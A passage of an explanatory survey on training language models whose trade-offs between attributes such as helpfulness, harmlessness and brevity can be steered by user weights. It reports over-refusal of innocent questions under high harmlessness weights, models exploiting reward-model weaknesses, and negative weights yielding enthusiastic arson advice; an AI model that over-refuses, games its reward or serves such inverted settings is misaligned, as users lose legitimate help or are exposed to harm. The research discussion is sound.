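Mistral-7B is far weaker than current assistants, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues compared DPA with SteerLM and Zephyr-β. Other developers had trained Zephyr-β from the same checkpoint by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Zephyr-β takes no preference vector, so it offers a single trade-off between attributes.

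The first test, which included the SteerLM comparison described earlier, used 2,000 held-out prompts and ten directions, and the developers' own reward model graded the responses. After one round, DPA had a wider front than SteerLM and also beat DPO, and each further round pushed DPA's front outwards. The design of the comparison partly explains DPO's result, because DPO was never trained for brevity.

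The second test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own, and the score is how often the model wins. DPA beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo may have different preferences, and that fitting one closely doesn't guarantee success with the other. Keeping the best of sixteen answers favors both good answers and ones the reward model overrates, and repeated rounds can reinforce both. The first test can't separate good answers from overrated ones because it was graded by the same reward model. The gap is more worrying because the helpfulness ratings came from GPT-4, which is closely related to the AlpacaEval judge. If the gains carry over only partly to that judge, they may carry over even less to users who judge helpfulness differently from GPT-4.

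The judge's bias towards longer answers can also inflate the win rates of wordy models, according to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). A DPA model can therefore score lower for following a request for brevity. This bias can't easily explain the whole gap, because at (1, 0) nothing discourages length, and a large real gain in helpfulness should still have been visible.

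AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes it as using a statistical model to separate the effect of length from that of quality and estimate which answer would win if both were equally long. The correction is imperfect, since in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the length requested in the prompts made one model's corrected win rate vary between 23% and 29%.

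Even with a perfect correction, the test would measure how well answers suit one judge with one set of preferences, which is a poor test of a model meant to suit many users. A better test would give the judge each user's weights, as Mao and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues didn't compare DPA with DPO in this way, so their results are stronger evidence that the weights control the trade-off, as scored by their reward model, than that users would prefer the answers.

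### Harm that the reward model misses

DPA depends on its reward model to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could amplify the reward model's biases, and that if the reward model fails to recognize harmful content, the fine-tuned model could produce it.

None of the ten outputs measures harm directly. A clear and accurate answer to someone who wants to poison a neighbor could score well on instruction-following, truthfulness and correctness. GPT-4 may have marked such answers down for helpfulness or overall quality, but users can't choose to give harm more weight, because it has no score of its own.

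Adding a harmlessness score would let users ask for safer answers, but they could also give it a negative weight. Suppose two answers both score 60 for helpfulness, but one scores 90 for harmlessness and the other 10. With weights of (0.8, −0.6) for helpfulness and harmlessness, the safe answer gets 48 − 54 = −6 and the dangerous one gets 48 − 6 = 42. A developer could leave such directions out of training, as Wang and colleagues left out positive weights on verbosity, but that alone wouldn't stop a user from typing them in.

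## Training one model for every choice of weights

DPA keeps the best of sixteen answers and discards the rest. Most other methods for training a weight-conditioned policy use reinforcement learning, which also learns from poor answers by making them less likely. A typical training step goes like this:

1. Draw a preference vector w at random, for instance 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness.
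2. Give the model a prompt together with w and have it write several responses.
3. Score each response on every attribute and compute its weighted sum under w.
4. Adjust the model so that, when it receives w, responses with above-average sums become more likely and the others less likely.

A refusal may have an above-average sum under one w and a below-average sum under another, and the model learns to use the weights from such differences. Over many steps, training maximizes

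E over w ∼ p of J_w(π), where J_w(π) = w₁J₁(π) + … + wₖJₖ(π).

Jᵢ(π) is the average score on attribute i when the policy π receives the weights w, and p is the distribution from which the developers draw w. As in RLHF, they usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They also have to choose p and decide how to give w to the model.

### Where the weights enter

The simplest way is to write the weights into the prompt. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, most of them at Google, did this in their 2025 method, MO-ODPO. MAESTRO, by Lee and colleagues, uses prompts such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each attribute and an instruction to favor the higher-weighted one when attributes conflict. Multi-Objective Control (MOC), the method in *One Model for All*, replaces the words with a special marker for each attribute, followed by its weight. Unlike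 the word "harmless", a new marker has no meaning to the model before this training. MAESTRO's descriptions also help, since the method covered less of the range at extreme weights without them.

Other methods put the weights into the network's own parameters. They build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's large parameter matrices and trains a small correction to each. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, build the correction from separate pieces, each a learned pattern multiplied by a number that sets its strength. Eight pieces are the same for every user, and each attribute has one more:

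W = W₀ + (eight shared pieces) + s·w₁P₁ + … + s·wₖPₖ.

W₀ is the frozen matrix, Pᵢ is the pattern for attribute i, and s is a scale learned separately for each matrix during training. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the strength of its pattern in every layer, but does not necessarily make the response twice as harmless.

Conditional Language Policy (CLP), as Lee and colleagues describe it, keeps several copies of some parameters and blends them according to w. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) places this blending in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) give each attribute its own complete LoRA correction and sum the corrections, weighted by w. Their method, LambdaMix,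 resembles merging separately trained models, but it trains all the corrections together in a single run.

Karouzos and Aletras also tested several older designs on recent models. On the open model Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights moved LambdaMix's average helpfulness score by up to 1.93 points and its harmlessness score by up to 1.98. The most responsive rival weight-conditioned method was putting the weights in the prompt, which moved the scores by only 0.30 and 0.38. The other rivals included Panacea and MOC. The gap was much smaller on Qwen3-4B, where LambdaMix's scores moved by 0.79 and 0.32 and MOC's by 0.58 and 0.30.

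Panacea's weak response shows that putting weights into the parameters isn't enough. When Karouzos and Aletras fixed either the mixture of corrections or the reward weights during training, LambdaMix stopped responding too, and neither score moved by more than 0.18. The model has to receive different weights during training and be rewarded according to them.

It isn't settled whether supplying the user's reward weights through the prompt works better than supplying them through the model's parameters, since Lee and colleagues found that their prompt-based method performed much better than Panacea, and Karouzos and Aletras didn't test MAESTRO.

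Each team also had to reimplement the competing methods in its own training set-up, and a reimplementation can easily do worse than the original.

When Lee and colleagues rebuilt MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B, the model gave similar answers whatever the weights, although the original work reported a wide spread with a larger model and full fine-tuning. They attribute the failure to their own set-up. The method depends heavily on its starting model. It has the model write two responses, labels the one with the higher weighted sum of rewards as preferred, and trains on that label with DPO. If one response is better on both attributes, it is preferred whatever the weights. The model can therefore learn how the weights matter only from pairs in which each response is better on a different attribute, and a model whose responses are all alike rarely writes such pairs.

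Panacea has handled the most attributes. Zhong and colleagues trained it on ten, including humorous, philosophical, concise and sycophantic, and tested 715 preference vectors. It covered the trade-offs far better than a merge of ten separate models. However, this test measured how well the model predicted sample texts in each style, not the quality of its own responses.

### Which weights to train on

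Developers rarely know which weights users will choose, so they pick a training distribution that seems reasonable. CLP draws all weight vectors with equal probability. Panacea does nearly the same, with extra draws that give one attribute all the weight. MOC uses eleven evenly spaced weight vectors, and LambdaMix starts with equal weights and gradually widens the range.

MO-ODPO draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that sum to one. With two attributes, the distribution has two parameters, (α₁, α₂). At (1, 1), every split is equally likely. At (5, 5), the draws cluster near an even split, and about 96% of them give both attributes at least a fifth of the weight. At (0.5, 0.5), they cluster near the extremes, and about 41% give one attribute more than nine tenths of the weight. According to Lee and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues got their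 best results with parameters of 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another.

Lee and colleagues compared the three settings of the distribution by training the same model with each. For harmlessness and helpfulness, (5, 5) worked best. For humor and helpfulness, it worked worst and the model produced only a narrow range of trade-offs, while (0.5, 0.5) restored much of the range. A developer who tuned the distribution on one pair of attributes would therefore have chosen a poor setting for the other.

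Maximizing average reward can also make a model worse for uncommon weights. Suppose 90% of the weights sampled in training fall in an easy region and 10% in a hard one. One policy scores 8 in the easy region and 4 in the hard one, and another scores 7 and 5. The first averages 7.6 and the second 6.8, so training favors the first, even though it serves people in the hard region worse. If more than 10% of users choose weights in the hard region, the developer has optimized for a different population from the one using the model.

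### How MAESTRO chooses its weights

MAESTRO changes the distribution during training. It pairs the policy with an adversary, a small routine that moves the Dirichlet parameters towards weights where the policy currently does badly. The objective is

max over π, min over α, of E over w ∼ Dir(α) of J_w(π).

The policy is trained to raise the expected weighted sum, and the adversary is trained to lower it. An adversary that picked only the worst preference vector could jump from one vector to another. Lee and colleagues keep each α between 0.001 and 100 so that the adversary's draws always vary somewhat.

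Each round begins with eight prompts. The program draws weights for them from the current distribution, has the model respond, and computes a return R for each response. It then calculates, for each attribute i,

gᵢ = average of (R − average R) × (ln wᵢ − expected ln wᵢ),

and multiplies αᵢ by e^(−ηgᵢ), where η is 0.1 for two attributes. If responses do badly whenever humor has a high weight, g for humor is negative and its α grows, so later draws favor humor. If balanced weights do worst, both α's grow and the draws move towards the middle. The changes are gradual: a g of −0.5 raises α by about 5%.

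The program then draws weights from the updated distribution for 64 more prompts and trains the policy on the responses. It uses PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. For each attribute, the program estimates how much better or worse the response was than expected, then combines these estimates using the weights w.

Before computing the adversary's R as a weighted sum, the program compares each score with the other seven in the batch so that an attribute with large numbers doesn't dominate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the update a heuristic rather than an exact step towards the minimax objective. Rescaling the scores by their known ranges gave similar results, so the main advantage of the comparison is that developers don't need to know those ranges.

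A bigger limitation is that a low weighted sum doesn't always mean poor service. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the best available sums were 7.6 and 7.8 for the people with strong preferences but only 6.5 for the person with equal weights, so even a perfect policy would give that person the lowest sum. MAESTRO's adversary selects weights with low returns rather than weights where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return, so training may keep returning to weights that the policy already serves well. Lee and colleagues found that the adversary favored balanced weights, but this would be expected whether the policy served those weights poorly or their best achievable sums were simply lower.

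*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. It trains a small network to choose weights for each prompt, partly by favoring weights for which the current model can easily produce good responses. This may make training steadier, but it gives the model less practice with weights for which good responses are harder to produce.

### MAESTRO's results on Llama 2

Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, with eleven preference vectors for each pair of attributes. Their main measure was hypervolume, the size of the region of scores above a low reference point that a method's results match or beat. In the earlier example, with (0, 0) as the reference point, answers A, B and C together cover an area of 55, while B alone covers 42. A method can therefore raise its hypervolume by producing better answers or a wider choice of them.

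The table shows results on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful questions. Bone Soups, the strongest rival, merges separately trained models.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humor–helpful | Training, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | at least 18.78 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 20.12 |

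Training a separate model for each of the eleven preference vectors took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 hours per model. MAESTRO handled all the weights with roughly the compute needed for one of those models, and its trade-offs were about as good or better. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lowest weighted sum among the eleven vectors was 0.76 with MAESTRO, up from 0.41 with Bone Soups.

The advantage nearly disappeared when the model summarized Reddit posts, with summary quality and faithfulness as the attributes. MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.48, and Bone Soups' was 1.47. Adjustable weights help little when one response can do well on every attribute, and these two reward models barely conflicted. They ordered 44% of response pairs the same way, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model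 for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every setting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly.

Because MAESTRO's weights are ordinary text, a user can also name an attribute that wasn't part of its training. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the text before the prompt, asking for humor and helpfulness instead. The model covered most of the range of one trained on that pair, and four to five times the range of the starting model with the same prompts. This suggests the model learned something general about following percentages. The test was fairly easy, though, because both pairs include helpfulness. The description of humor also calls for brief, casual replies and the description of helpfulness for thorough, detailed ones, so a model could cover part of the range by changing the length.

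Lee and colleagues rescored the same responses with reward models not used in training, to check whether the methods had only learned to score well on the training reward models. MAESTRO still scored higher than the other methods. Rewards-in-Context's scores dropped sharply, which makes sense because it learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models.

The new scores also revealed a fault that affected every method trained on the HH-RLHF conversations. With a high weight on harmlessness, the models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. These refusals scored high on the reward model used in training and low on the new one. The models had followed the weights as the training reward model defined them, but a user who asks for harmlessness presumably still wants innocent questions answered.

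### Matching the scores to the weights

*One Model for All* introduces MOC with a game in which a fisherman spends each of 200 steps fishing or gathering wood. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so he collects about 100 items however he divides his time. With weights of 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish, gathering only wood scores 60 points, while a 60/40 split scores 36 + 16 = 52. Training on the weighted sum therefore teaches the model to gather only wood, just as it would with a weight of 0.9 for wood. MOC instead learned to collect wood and fish roughly in proportion to the weights.

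If a weight of 0.6 on wood means that the user values a piece of wood one and a half times as much as a fish, all wood is the right answer. If it means that the user wants about 60% of the items to be wood, all wood is clearly wrong. Most people moving a slider probably expect something closer to the second meaning, but a weighted sum uses the first.

MOC combines the two readings. It maximizes the weighted sum but adds a penalty when the reward vector is too far from the preference vector. To make them comparable, it rescales each score r to

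1 + (r − average) / (2 × standard deviation),

using running averages from training. The penalty applies when the mean squared difference between the rescaled scores and the weights exceeds 0.1. At each step, the program chooses the balance between the two goals that gives the shortest combined gradient. In theory this direction improves both goals unless no direction can. Calculating it exactly would be too expensive for a language model, so the developers use a cheaper approximation, which lets them train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

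With this rescaling, a weight of 1 matches an average score, and a weight of 0 matches a score two standard deviations below average. The penalty therefore treats weights partly as target scores. Like the conversion rules in Rewards-in-Context, it steers the model toward low scores on attributes the user doesn't care about. The weighted sum favors higher scores, but only on attributes with nonzero weight.

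On Llama 2 7B, MOC reached a hypervolume of 14.18 for humor and helpfulness, compared with 6.77 for the best rival. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it reached 10.22, compared with 9.26. These figures aren't comparable with MAESTRO's, because hypervolume depends on the reference point. The developers also used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the results fall in the same order as the weights and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. MOC scored 1.00 on both pairs, but merged models scored 1.00 and 0.96, so the measure barely distinguishes the two methods. With three attributes, MOC's average fell to 0.66, compared with 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context.

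Removing each goal in turn showed that the method needs both the weighted sum and the matching penalty for good control. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full version had a tau of 0.96 and a hypervolume of 10.9. These fell to 0.56 and 6.3 with only the weighted sum, and to 0.02 and 1.9 with only the penalty.

All these scores come from the reward models used in training, and the sample responses are less impressive. When asked how to get close to a crocodile safely, the model with all its weight on humor recommended "a really big hat". With equal weights, it suggested enchantments and leather armor, advice suited to a video game. With all the weight on helpfulness, it suggested approaching slowly or throwing food, which is also unsafe.

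### Trade-offs that weighted sums miss

The fisherman's possible results lie on a straight line, so a weighted sum picks one end or the other. When the results curve inward, it misses the middle altogether, as with answer E earlier. Take three answers scoring (9, 2), (3, 9) and (5, 5) for helpfulness and brevity. None beats another on both attributes. If helpfulness has weight w and brevity has 1 − w, their weighted sums are

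2 + 7w, 9 − 6w and 5.

The first answer scores higher than the third whenever w is above 3/7, and the second scores higher than the third whenever w is below 2/3. Every w falls in at least one of these ranges, so the third answer never scores highest. It comes closest when w is 7/13, where it scores about 0.77 points below the other two.

Zhong and colleagues prove that such gaps disappear when the scores are averages over many responses. A policy can mix any two others in any proportion, as the model that alternated between B and C did. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, and each point on its Pareto front has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights.

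The proof assumes that the model can represent every mixture of responses, which Lee and colleagues call an idealization for any single model. A mixture still doesn't give any single user the in-between answer.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model softens the problem. With this penalty, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(weighted sum / β),

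where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the three answers were equally likely at first, β is 1 and the weights are equal, the policy writes the (5, 5) answer about 19% of the time. If the starting model strongly favored that answer, it could even remain the most common one. But then the user gets it because of the starting model and not because of the weights.

For language models, this probably matters least for attributes such as length, because an essay can usually be shortened a little at a time and good intermediate answers tend to exist. It may matter more where the main options are to refuse or to answer fully, because a partial answer can be less useful than a full one and riskier than a refusal. If a partial answer scores poorly enough on usefulness and safety, no choice of weights will produce it, although some users would prefer it to either extreme.

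Tchebycheff scalarization, the shortfall rule that selected answer E, also picks (5, 5) if the ideal is (9, 9) and the weight on helpfulness is between 0.4 and about 0.64. Zhong and colleagues tried this rule in Panacea, but with DPO it gave slightly lower hypervolumes than the weighted sum (0.317 against 0.322 on one model, and 0.334 against 0.337 on another). They consider it less suitable for RLHF, where developers would need to know the highest possible reward for each attribute.

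Another option is to maximize one attribute while requiring a minimum on the others. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) trains models this way, with adjustable minimums, and reports matching or beating its baselines on real datasets. In the three-answer example, maximizing helpfulness with a brevity score of at least 4 selects (5, 5). The user has to choose the minimums and, as with target scores, can choose one that no useful answer meets.

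## Combining or choosing among several models

A developer can also train several models, each for a different attribute or mixture of attributes. The user's weights are applied afterwards, so the developer doesn't have to guess during training which weights users will choose. However, intermediate trade-offs come from a rule for combining the models, and every such rule relies on an assumption that can fail.

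### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune one copy of the same pre-trained model for each attribute. The copies have the same architecture, so a program can average their parameters number by number. If θ₁ is the list of parameters of the helpfulness expert, θ₂ that of the harmlessness expert and so on, the model for weights w is

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ.

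The developer stores one expert per attribute but runs only their weighted average, which takes no more compute than running a single expert. However, a provider serving many people at once needs a separate average for each choice of weights.

The method assumes that the averaged model scores at least as high on every attribute as the experts' scores averaged with the same weights. If two experts score 8 and 4 for harmlessness, their equal mixture should score at least 6. Rame and colleagues found that this held when the experts shared a pre-trained starting point, which keeps their parameters close together, but it fails for models trained from scratch. They also assume that the averaged models lie on the Pareto front. On news summaries by LLaMA 7B, an early open model, the area between the results and an ideal point was 0.367 for the averaged models and 0.340 for models trained separately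 for each weighting (lower is better). On Reddit summaries the figures were 1.176 and 1.186, so two training runs did about as well as a separate run for each weighting.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, use a toy model with two parameters, x and y, to show how averaging can go wrong. The rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their average is (2, 0). With equal weights on the two rewards, this average scores −3.5, while the best point, (2, −0.6), scores −2.6. The second reward falls off four times as steeply along y as the first, so a good compromise has a y-value closer to the second expert's. Plain averaging doesn't account for this difference in steepness.

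The proposed remedy is to train the experts on mixed rewards from the start. Training on 60/40 and 40/60 mixtures puts the experts at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), and their average, (2, −0.58), scores almost exactly −2.6.

Each expert's training reward gives a share β to its main attribute and divides the rest equally among the others. Each expert's shares form one column of a matrix B, and the merging coefficients λ solve Bλ = w, where w is the user's weights. With two attributes and β = 0.7, a user with weights (0.6, 0.4) gets 75% of the first expert and 25% of the second, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. A user with weights (0.9, 0.1) gets 150% of the first and −50% of the second, so the method has to extrapolate beyond the experts as well as interpolate between them. Developers also have to choose β, and Lee and colleagues found that the method is sensitive to this choice.

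On Llama 2 7B, Bone Soups reached a hypervolume of 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 1.06 for Rewarded Soups, and 1.24 for helpfulness and humor, compared with 1.12. Reward models and GPT-4 did all the grading.

### Adding directions to a model

Instead of averaging whole models, a developer can store the change that each training run made to the base model's parameters and add the changes in chosen amounts:

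θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ_help + λ₂τ_verb.

Here θ₀ is the base model, and each τ is the change from training on one attribute. The coefficients don't have to sum to one. Adding the changes gives predictable results only if their effects on the model's output also add up, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

Erdogan therefore trains a linear approximation of the model, known as its tangent space:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ.

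J(x) is a measure of how much each output would change if each parameter moved slightly. In this approximation, the combined effect of two parameter changes is exactly the sum of their separate effects. The developer stores the base model and one τ per attribute, and relies on the approximation staying accurate as the changes grow.

Erdogan used DPO to train a helpfulness direction and a verbosity direction for the very small model Llama 3.2 1B, with 6,000 pairs of answers for each. Compared with adding ordinary DPO changes, the tangent-space version gave higher helpfulness at similar or lower verbosity across almost the whole range. The difference was clearest when Erdogan held the helpfulness coefficient at 1 and raised the verbosity coefficient to as high as 5. The tangent-space results changed smoothly, while the results of ordinary addition changed abruptly or lost much of their helpfulness.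 Ordinary addition reached lower verbosity at some settings, but with very unhelpful answers.

Training took about 3.5 hours per attribute instead of 2.5. This is early evidence that directions can add cleanly, since it covers one pair of attributes and the scores come from 100 prompts and the reward model that Wang and colleagues built for DPA. In both versions the two directions were already nearly at right angles in most layers, so that evidently isn't enough to make addition work.

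### Mixing predictions

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, leave the experts' parameters alone. In their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), each expert assigns a probability to every possible next token s, and the program picks the token with the highest

π₁(s)^w₁ × π₂(s)^w₂ × … × πₖ(s)^wₖ.

Suppose a helpfulness expert gives "Sure" 60%, "Generally" 30% and "Sorry" 10%, while a harmlessness expert gives them 5%, 25% and 70%. With equal weights, the products are about 0.17, 0.27 and 0.26, so the answer starts with "Generally". Averaging the probabilities would have led to "Sorry" instead. Multiplication favors words to which no expert gives a very low probability.

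The rule follows from the previous section's formula for the ideal policy under a drift penalty of strength β. For an expert on attribute i alone, that policy is proportional to π₀ × e^(rᵢ/β), where π₀ is the starting model. Multiplying the experts with weights that sum to one gives

π₀ × e^((w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ)/β),

which is the ideal policy for the weighted sum. This requires that every expert be optimal for its attribute and that all share a starting model and a penalty. Real experts only come close, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one token at a time may also lose quality. But they prove that averaging parameters lacks even this idealized guarantee.

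MOD has to keep every expert in memory and run each one for every token. The experts can differ in size but must divide text into the same tokens. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of a model made by averaging the experts' parameters.

Mixing three models, one trained for coding, one for safety and one for general quality, gave less predictable results. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a programming test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With equal weights, it scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models alone.

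MOD also accepts negative weights. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, it gave enthusiastic advice to someone asking how to burn down their parents' house. Averaging the models' parameters instead produced only the word "Start", repeatedly. Shi and colleagues point out that this use of MOD doesn't require training an unsafe model, because a negative weight reverses the effect of an expert trained towards harmlessness. A provider offering MOD would have to block such weights itself.

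More objectives also make the task harder. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a method that recalculates the weights for each block of text to help whichever objective is doing worst. The method beat fixed equal weights with up to ten values, rights and duties as objectives, but the lowest objective score fell under both methods as more objectives were added.

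### Objectives stated in words

MOD needs a trained expert for every attribute, so it can't serve a user who asks for something new. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, replace the experts with one model that receives a different instruction for each objective, such as "use concise language". The score of a token s on objective k is

β log [π(s | instruction k) / π(s | no instruction)].

A token that becomes three times as likely under the instruction scores about 1.1β. This requires no training or reward model, but it assumes that the model can already follow the instruction well enough to act as an expert on it.

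As the response grows, the program keeps a running total Tₖ for each objective and shifts weight towards those that are behind:

new wₖ ∝ (user's wₖ) × e^(−Tₖ/τ).

The number τ controls how far the weights can move from the user's. The program multiplies the instructed predictions together, using the new weights as in MOD, and then multiplies the result by the same model's prediction when given all the objectives and the user's original weights in one prompt. It then makes 80 small adjustments that move the result further from what the uninstructed model would have written.

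Shifting the weights can work against the user. Suppose someone sets expertise to 0.8 and accessibility to 0.2, and the totals reach 3 and 1. With τ at its default of 1, the new weights are about 0.35 and 0.65, so accessibility now counts for more. This suits people who want every objective met to some degree, but someone who sets expertise to 0.8 normally wants it to take priority.

Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 questions, each with four equally weighted preferences. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference. OPAD, the strongest competing method on Qwen3-8B, also adjusts the model's predictions during use, but it treats the preferences as one combined instruction.

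| Method | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, worst preference | Llama 3.2 1B, average | Llama 3.2 1B, worst preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences given | 3.66 | 2.34 | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 4.19 | 3.23 | 3.07 | 2.00 |
| OPAD | 4.28 | 3.39 | 2.99 | 1.88 |
| MATO | 4.30 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 2.25 |

On the larger model, writing the preferences into the prompt achieved more than four fifths of MATO's gain in average score, and MATO barely beat OPAD. MATO's advantage was larger on the small model.

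A separate test varied the weights on helpfulness and humor. Prompting gave good answers, but its trade-offs were poorly spread. MATO's were much better spread, though the trained methods, including MOD, still moved most smoothly between the extremes. The trained methods generally had lower overall scores, and Luo and colleagues found that they were more prone to exploiting weaknesses in the reward models.

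MATO shifts computation from training to use. It took 0.16 seconds per token, or between 0.12 and 0.15 when its differently instructed copies ran in parallel, compared with 0.12 for MOD and 0.05 for Rewards-in-Context. Without parallel running, a 300-token answer takes 48 seconds with MATO and 15 with Rewards-in-Context. Rewards-in-Context needed 3.4 hours of training, but on the same hardware its faster generation would make up for that after roughly 370 such answers. MATO therefore suits objectives that change often or that few people share.

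### Keeping a few models

All of these methods try to provide a different model for every choice of weights. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) ask how many models people need. In the earlier example, the best answer for any choice of weights was the thorough A, the in-between B or the one-line C. A user loses at most 12% of the best score if only A and C are kept, and up to 33% if only B is kept.

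Their algorithm, PALM, looks for such a portfolio in three stages:

1. Lay out a grid of possible weights, with finer steps among small weights, where a change from 0.10 to 0.05 halves an attribute's importance.
2. Train a model for the grid point where the existing models might fall furthest short, and repeat until none can fall short by more than a set tolerance.
3. Discard any model that the others make unnecessary.

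The second stage saves most of the training. The best achievable score at in-between weights is at most the corresponding average of the best scores at the surrounding weights, so the program can often confirm that an existing model is good enough without training another.

The guarantee is that for every w, some model π in the portfolio satisfies

J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) × (best achievable J_w) − δ.

J_w is the weighted sum minus any drift penalty, and "best achievable" means the best the chosen training method can deliver. With d attributes and two tolerances μ and α, ε is at most 2μ and δ is at most 3dαR + 2μF, where R is the largest possible total reward and F the largest penalty. The portfolio has at most d(2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α))^(d−1) models. For two attributes with μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this limit is about 557 models, so the bound is of little practical use.

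The measured portfolios were far smaller. For each task, the table gives the largest portfolio, its worst loss on the weights that Kim and colleagues tested, and the loss from the same number of evenly spaced weights.

| Task | Attributes | Kept | Worst loss | Worst loss, evenly spaced | Optimized during search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6–13 |
| Safety questions | 2 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 8 |
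| General assistant | 3 | 6 | about 0% | 1.0% | 14 |
| HelpSteer prompts | 4 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 11–12 |

The comparison gives PALM an advantage in training effort, because PALM optimized more models than it kept, while the evenly spaced portfolios needed no search. For the safety and assistant tasks, the "models" were weight settings for MOD, which still has to run all its experts.

If the weighted sum captures what people want, these results favor a short menu over continuous control. On the safety questions, a single setting lost up to 44% of the best score, but two settings lost at most 5.4%, so a slider with a hundred positions could have added little. Developers can also test every item on a short menu for harmful behavior. Users who can't put numbers on their preferences can compare sample answers, much as Bing Copilot's users once chose between accurate, balanced and creative modes.

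A small loss in score can still come with a large difference in content. Kim and colleagues asked a model whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. With all the weight on general quality, the model replied that it depends on your perspective. At about 70% quality and 30% safety, it replied that people generally consider it wrong. With all the weight on safety, it replied that killing them is not wrong, and its reply at equal weights was nearly the same. A user moving a slider steadily from quality to safety would therefore get these three answers in turn, although no attribute measured the model's view on killing animals. PALM's three-item menu included all three, while the evenly spaced menu missed the reply that people generally consider it wrong.

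The number of models needed depends on how many independent attributes matter. The HelpSteer portfolios, built for four attributes, did only moderately worse on weightings of all 19 scores from the same reward model, probably because many of the scores rise and fall together. If attributes vary independently and users combine them freely, the number of models needed could grow quickly, and continuous control would be more useful. Kim and colleagues show that the bound on that number grows much more slowly if each user cares about only a few attributes, even when different users care about different ones.

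## How people state their weights

All these methods need a preference vector, which researchers usually supplied in the experiments. In a product, it has to come from the person using the model, who may never have thought about how much brevity matters compared with helpfulness. That person can type numbers, choose from a menu, compare pairs of answers, or use the model while a program infers the weights.

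### Typing numbers

Typing weights is quick but requires the most knowledge. You have to know what the reward model scores as "helpful", whether the weights must sum to one, and whether a zero means indifference or, as in Rewards-in-Context, a request for the lowest score. It also helps to know at which weights the answer changes, because a small adjustment can leave it the same, as in the three-answer example.

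People don't naturally describe their preferences as trade-offs either. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records the preferences of 1,500 people, who rated the importance of various attributes from 0 to 100 before talking to any model. After each conversation, they rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing their favorite response. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives the averages for 1,396 of them. The third column below turns the survey averages into weights by dividing each by their total.

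| Attribute | Importance in the survey | Share of weight | Importance in actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 16.4% | 82.6 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 16.3% | 79.4 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 15.9% | 82.6 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 14.8% | 72.1 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | 13.9% | 66.0 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 12.8% | 62.1 |
| Reflecting my values | 54.2 | 9.9% | 67.0 |

Seven equal weights would be 14.3% each, so these weights are nearly equal. The survey let people rate every attribute as important, and 33 people gave all seven the same rating. Requiring weights to sum to one forces people to choose between attributes, but they then have to work out what they would give up.

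"Reflecting my values" came last in the survey but ahead of creativity and diversity when people explained their choices. This may be partly because about 60% of the conversations were deliberately about values or controversial subjects. The same person may want different weights when discussing politics than when asking for recipes.

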